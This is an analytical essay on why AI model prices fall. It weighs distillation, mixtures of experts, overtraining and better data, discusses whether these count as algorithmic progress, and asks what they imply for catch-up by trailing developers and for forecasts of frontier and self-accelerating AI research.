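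Xiao and colleagues found that four of five pruned or distilled models had a lower density than the models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density. This weakens Byrnes's case less than it seems to, because the comparison that matters for prices is with ordinary models of the same size, and a student can be better than those even if it is less dense than its teacher.

Mixtures of experts can also lower prices without making models smaller. Llama 3.1 405B cost $3.50 per million tokens in July 2024 and scored 50 on GPQA Diamond. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 cost $0.48 and scored 57. DeepSeek-V3 is larger, with 671 billion parameters, but it was cheap because it activates only 37 billion of them per token, about one-eleventh of Llama's count. This design also preserves knowledge. Li found that a mixture's total parameter count predicts its factual recall better than its active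 count does.

Among open models, Gundlach and colleagues found mixture-of-experts models along much of the frontier at moderate and high prices, while dense models were the best value at the lowest scores. Prices also fell fastest at high scores, by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7 in the bottom band. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation or mixtures of experts as possible reasons, and the pattern fits both.

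Overtraining accounts for another part of the fall. The investment firm a16z listed it among the causes of falling prices in 2024. Under the refitted formula, if tokens per parameter grow 3.1-fold a year from the Chinchilla ratio, a model can shrink at the same loss by a factor of about 1.7 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.3 in the third. For models already as overtrained as Llama 3 8B, another year of the same growth allows a reduction by a factor of only about 1.1.

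Better text and training recipes also lower the price by allowing smaller models. Patel and Han's experiments imply that training efficiency improves 1.57 times a year. The size of a compute-optimal model grows with the square root of its training compute, so this gain allows a model about 1.25 times smaller each year. The table divides a yearly fall of 3.5 times among these causes.

| Cause | If overtraining still has room | If models are already heavily overtrained |
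|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Better text and recipes | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Distillation, mixtures of experts, serving software and shorter answers | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The last group accounts for between half and three-quarters of the fall on a logarithmic scale. For distillation to be the main cause, it would have to supply nearly all of that group's share if the group accounts for half the fall, and about two-thirds if it accounts for three-quarters. Byrnes could be right about the smallest models, but the claim looks too strong for the market as a whole. The estimate is rough because it converts loss into size, and because models wrote some of the better text, which makes training on it a form of distillation.

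### Data that would separate the causes

Serving software is the easiest cause to isolate. Researchers could run an old open model on the same chip with each year's serving software and record the cost per token. Such software now includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Published prices can't replace this test for closed models, because sellers rarely change a model's price after release. Any saving from software or lower margins appears only in the price of the next model, combined with the effect of the change in size.

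To separate the other causes of the price fall, developers would have to disclose each cheap model's active and total parameters, training tokens, teacher models and tokens used per answer. Google doesn't publish parameter counts for most Gemini models, so even how much of their price fall comes from smaller size is usually a guess.

Testing Byrnes's claim also requires a training experiment repeated over several years. Each year, a developer would train two models of the same size on the same text, one with the best teacher model then available and one without a teacher. The developer would then estimate how much larger the model without a teacher would have to be to match the other. If that multiple keeps growing, better teachers are still pushing prices down. If it stays at about the 2.5 times that Google's early Gemma tests implied, the continuing fall in prices must have other causes.

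## Do these gains count as algorithmic progress?

Distillation counts as algorithmic progress if progress is measured by how cheaply a developer can match an existing model's abilities, but mostly not if it is measured by how fast the best models are improving or how much a lab could achieve with a fixed supply of compute. Overtraining is hardly progress in training methods, since it uses more training compute to produce a model that needs less compute to run.

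### For and against counting distilled models

Aaron Scher includes distilled models in his estimates of catch-up progress and calls it unprincipled to leave them out. Developers who try to match an existing capability will by default use models that already have it, whether to write training text, supply target probabilities or help with the engineering. An estimate that excludes this help describes a situation that few such developers are in.

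The usual way of counting research compute supports Scher. When a company trains a Transformer, nobody counts the compute Google used for the experiments behind the design. Those experiments happened once, and everyone can use the result. An existing teacher was also trained once and can be reused, so it may seem inconsistent to count its compute but not that of the experiments.

A teacher model differs from a published idea such as the Transformer in two ways. Anyone who reads about the Transformer can use it, but distillation requires access to a teacher. The Transformer also improves models of every strength, including the best in the world, while a teacher mainly passes on what it can already do. Scher accepts the point about access and notes that companies sometimes deny rivals access to their models.

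A commenter on Scher's post argued that if a model had to learn from one trained with much more compute, its own low training compute doesn't show that a newcomer could have made it with so little. The commenter concluded that the trend would then be less alarming for anyone trying to control the spread of AI.

Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models because their formula explains a model's capability by the compute of its final training run and the quality of its methods. Suppose two models were each trained with 10²³ FLOP, but one learned from a teacher trained with 10²⁵. If that student does better, the formula attributes the whole difference to its methods, including the part that came from the teacher's compute. This objection doesn't really contradict Scher's argument, because Ho's team is asking how much capability a training run produces, while Scher is asking what resources a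 follower needs.

Even if distillation counts as an algorithmic advance, it may not explain a continuing trend. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* said distillation gives a one-time gain unless the method improves. Byrnes replied that as teacher models improve, smaller and smaller students can reach a given score.

But if a new method improves a teacher, and its student improves only as a result, counting both gains would count one advance in methods twice.

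### Data, algorithms and stored compute

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better training data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call "algorithmic" progress, a term they often apply to all gains that compute can't explain. He wants to treat data as a separate input. His example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger training set, which is much closer to the tasks developers test. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover.

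Millidge offers this as a judgment from experience and presents little data. He proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran much the same test for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* and found that newer text produced the larger gain, as Millidge had predicted. The gains from the text and the training recipe were largely independent. The sum of the two effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so at that small scale it makes sense to credit them separately.

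Byrnes reaches a similar view from nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms by a factor of 5, and that hardware and engineering account for the rest of the 600-fold fall.

Data and algorithms are harder to separate when models generate the training text. The commenter on Byrnes's post would count synthetic text as algorithmic, because better algorithms produce it. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, so its training data improved only because the program did.

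Neither "algorithmic progress" nor "data progress" describes the gains from distillation well. A teacher's outputs are data, but producing them took compute, most of it usually used to train the teacher. Both labels leave out that compute. Overtraining is easier to classify because it applies more compute to more text.

### Four tests

How the gains behave matters more than what people call them. This table applies four tests to each practice.

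| Test | Distillation | Overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Does it lower total compute, including any teacher's? | Not for one student, but possibly for many | Not in training, but over the model's life if people use it enough |
| Can it raise the best attainable capability? | Mainly by passing on skills that another method created | Perhaps indirectly, by making attempts cheaper |
| Would gains continue if the best teacher stopped improving? | For a while | Yes, until the model's size or the supply of text limits them |
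| Can a developer without a teacher get them? | No | Yes |

### Total compute

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation takes more compute than ordinary pretraining if the developer has to train a teacher for one student. It can take less if many students share the teacher, or if the developer would have trained the teacher anyway. In both cases the saving is real, but it comes from reusing a teacher whose own training took a lot of compute.

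Overtraining involves no teacher model whose compute must be counted, but it takes more training compute to reach the same loss. Running the smaller model saves enough compute to make up for this only if people use it heavily. Even then, the developer has only chosen a different point on a scaling curve that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

### The frontier

Epoch AI asked whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can still compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company in their position can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Only inventing better methods gives it a chance to overtake the leaders. The other two help it catch up, which will make it easier to overtake them later.

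Unlike most improvements in methods, distillation helps trailing developers more than leading ones. If every developer adopts a technique that doubles efficiency, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation narrows such a gap several-fold without closing it. For example, a fourfold saving in compute would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold.

The evidence for that guess is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the pretraining compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH. This difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on the benchmark. Across a wider set of benchmarks, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as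 an upper bound.

Distillation can help the best models when a teacher is ahead in one area, as R1 was in reasoning when DeepSeek used it to teach V3. But R1's reasoning skill came from reinforcement learning, so forecasters of frontier progress should attribute most of the advance to that rather than to distillation.

An overtrained model performs worse than a compute-optimal one trained with the same compute, at least when each gets a single attempt. But Patel and Han point out that developers overtrain frontier models partly to save compute during reinforcement learning, which requires a model to attempt many problems. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Overtraining may therefore raise the frontier indirectly, though Patel and Han did not measure this effect.

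### If the best teacher stopped improving

DeepSeek's distilled models give an idea of how much student models could still gain if their teacher never improved. Epoch AI lists these scores for R1, the teacher, and four of the Qwen models trained on its answers.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
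| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

If R1 had been the last teacher model, better distillation methods could have added little to the 7-billion-parameter student's MATH score, which was already within 4.5 points of R1's. There was more room for improvement on GPQA Diamond, where the student was 22 points behind. Developers could also have kept reducing the size of the student needed to reach a modest score.

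Both kinds of improvement would eventually have stopped. R1's scores would have been a rough limit on what these students could learn from its answers, though a student can sometimes beat its teacher. The smallest student scored far below R1. Epoch AI's analyst would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

Overtraining doesn't need a better teacher, but more text would add very little to a model as heavily overtrained as Llama 3 8B. If the best teachers stopped improving, most further gains in small models would soon have to come from better text and better methods.

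### Without access to a teacher

Overtraining a model requires only text and compute, while distillation also requires a stronger model. Late in 2026, some developers began to lose access to the stronger models they had used. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. By November, the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on practices that Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

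The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI, had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

That suggests some dependence on teachers, but a single anonymous account isn't enough to establish how much. A US rule that took effect on November 19 limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Later delays will be even harder to interpret because a company may lose chips and teachers at the same time. According to the same report, rival developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

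On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, at least some of Z.AI's progress came from the design rather than from a better teacher model.

People who know the industry disagree about how important distillation has been. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a US official who said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

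The story also describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

A developer that loses access to a teacher model keeps what it has already learned from it, and saved answers remain useful for training later models. The developer can also switch to an open-weight teacher, but this would leave it a few months behind the best closed models. That lag could grow if the makers of open models had themselves been learning from closed ones.

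Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a way to think about the long run. They compare a developer whose spending on compute never grows with a frontier developer whose spending grows every year. Both start with effective compute C₀ and benefit from better chips and shared improvements in methods and data. After t years their effective compute is:

fixed budget: C₀ × (g_a × g_h)^t

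frontier: C₀ × (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t

g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for methods and data, for hardware, and for the frontier developer's investment. The model has no separate term for teachers, but losing access to them would lower g_a for the follower. With the invented values g_a = 3, g_h = 1.3 and g_i = 4, the fixed-budget developer would take the following times to match what the frontier achieves in three years.

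| Follower's yearly gain from methods and data | Time to match three years of frontier progress |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.1 years |
| 2 times | 8.6 years |
| None, with better hardware only | 31 years |

Fogelson and colleagues likewise conclude that followers could catch up much more slowly if leading companies keep their advances to themselves.

### One model, different answers

DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in January 2025. It scored 59.1 on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the 57 that Epoch AI lists for DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier. By the 6ND rule, pretraining the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training it on R1's answers added almost no compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, the teacher, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

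| Measure | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Is the student an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training compute | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, 2.2 times less |
| Training compute including all of R1's | 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, 1.7 times more |
| Operations per token in use | 28 billion | 74 billion | Yes, 2.6 times fewer |

When all training compute is counted, the student's total is necessarily larger than V3's, because R1 was built on V3's base model and the student's total includes nearly all of V3's training as well as Qwen's. Adding the reinforcement learning of the R1 model that taught V3 would not change this result.

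The student was catch-up progress for a company that could download R1 and Qwen2.5 for free, but it did not advance the frontier, because it scored 12 points below its teacher. Its compute advantage at inference is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it reasons at length before answering. If its answers, including the reasoning, are more than 2.6 times as long as V3's, they take more compute than V3's.

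### Measuring how capabilities spread

Anyone estimating how widely a capability could spread should count the compute a later developer would need to match it. If that developer can easily get access to a teacher model, the total should leave out the teacher's training compute, and the trend should include distilled models. If access is uncertain, it makes sense to estimate one trend with distilled models and another without them. An overtrained model gives only an upper limit on the training compute a capability requires, because a larger model could have reached the same capability with less.

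The gap between leaders and followers also depends on how capability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues proved that, in their model, the gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap can last or keep growing.

Suppose a follower's model makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and a frontier model in 0.1 percent, and that a task fails if any step goes wrong. On a ten-step task, their success rates differ by only about 9 percentage points, at 90 and 99 percent. But the frontier model can complete tasks ten times as long with a 50 percent success rate, about 693 steps compared with 69 for the follower's model.

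Some dangers depend mainly on whether a model can do a specific task, such as helping a user reproduce a known software vulnerability. Catch-up progress is the right measure for these dangers, because a small student that can do the task may be nearly as dangerous as its teacher. It is less informative about dangers that depend on outperforming a defender who has the best available model.

### Forecasting the frontier

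A forecast of the best models should be based on the most capable models and exclude those distilled from stronger ones. It should include gains from better data, because better data helps the best models too. Overtraining matters less here if the forecast uses large models whose ratio of training tokens to parameters hasn't changed much.

Using a catch-up rate instead can make the forecast too high. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale. At their central values, better methods account for 0.30 of that, and growth in compute accounts for the other 0.25. If methods had improved at Scher's median catch-up rate of 16 times a year, they would have added 0.168 × ln 16, or 0.47 units. Adding the 0.25 from compute gives 0.72 units a year, about 30 percent more than the observed gain.

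This check depends on how much extra compute improves capability. The Llama 3.1 family implies a lower value than the average used here, and with that value a 16-fold rate would fit the observed trend. The calculation therefore shows how the wrong measure can distort a forecast, but it can't rule out fast progress at the frontier.

### Research with fixed compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether better algorithms could make AI improve very quickly while total compute stays constant. This question calls for the strictest measure, which counts all of the teacher's compute, because a lab with fixed compute has to use some of it to train any new teacher.

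The choice matters because it affects estimates of the return to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort triples each year, the return is 1 when efficiency also triples and ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, when efficiency grows tenfold, the highest growth estimate the paper lists. A higher return makes it more likely that AI systems could speed up their own development without more compute.

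The paper calculates that acceleration would become self-sustaining if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. It estimates the actual effect at around 9 percent, below that threshold. Doubling the return to research, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the estimated effect would then exceed it. If catch-up gains from other developers' teacher models inflated the estimate of efficiency growth, they could therefore make self-sustaining acceleration look possible when it isn't.

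Distillation and overtraining could still help such a lab in another way, by letting it use the large models it had already trained to make smaller research assistants. A student with 8 billion parameters takes about a ninth as much compute per token as a teacher with 70 billion, so the lab could run roughly nine copies of the student in place of one teacher. The extra copies would be useful only if the student could do the research well enough, and they would still compete with experiments for the same chips.
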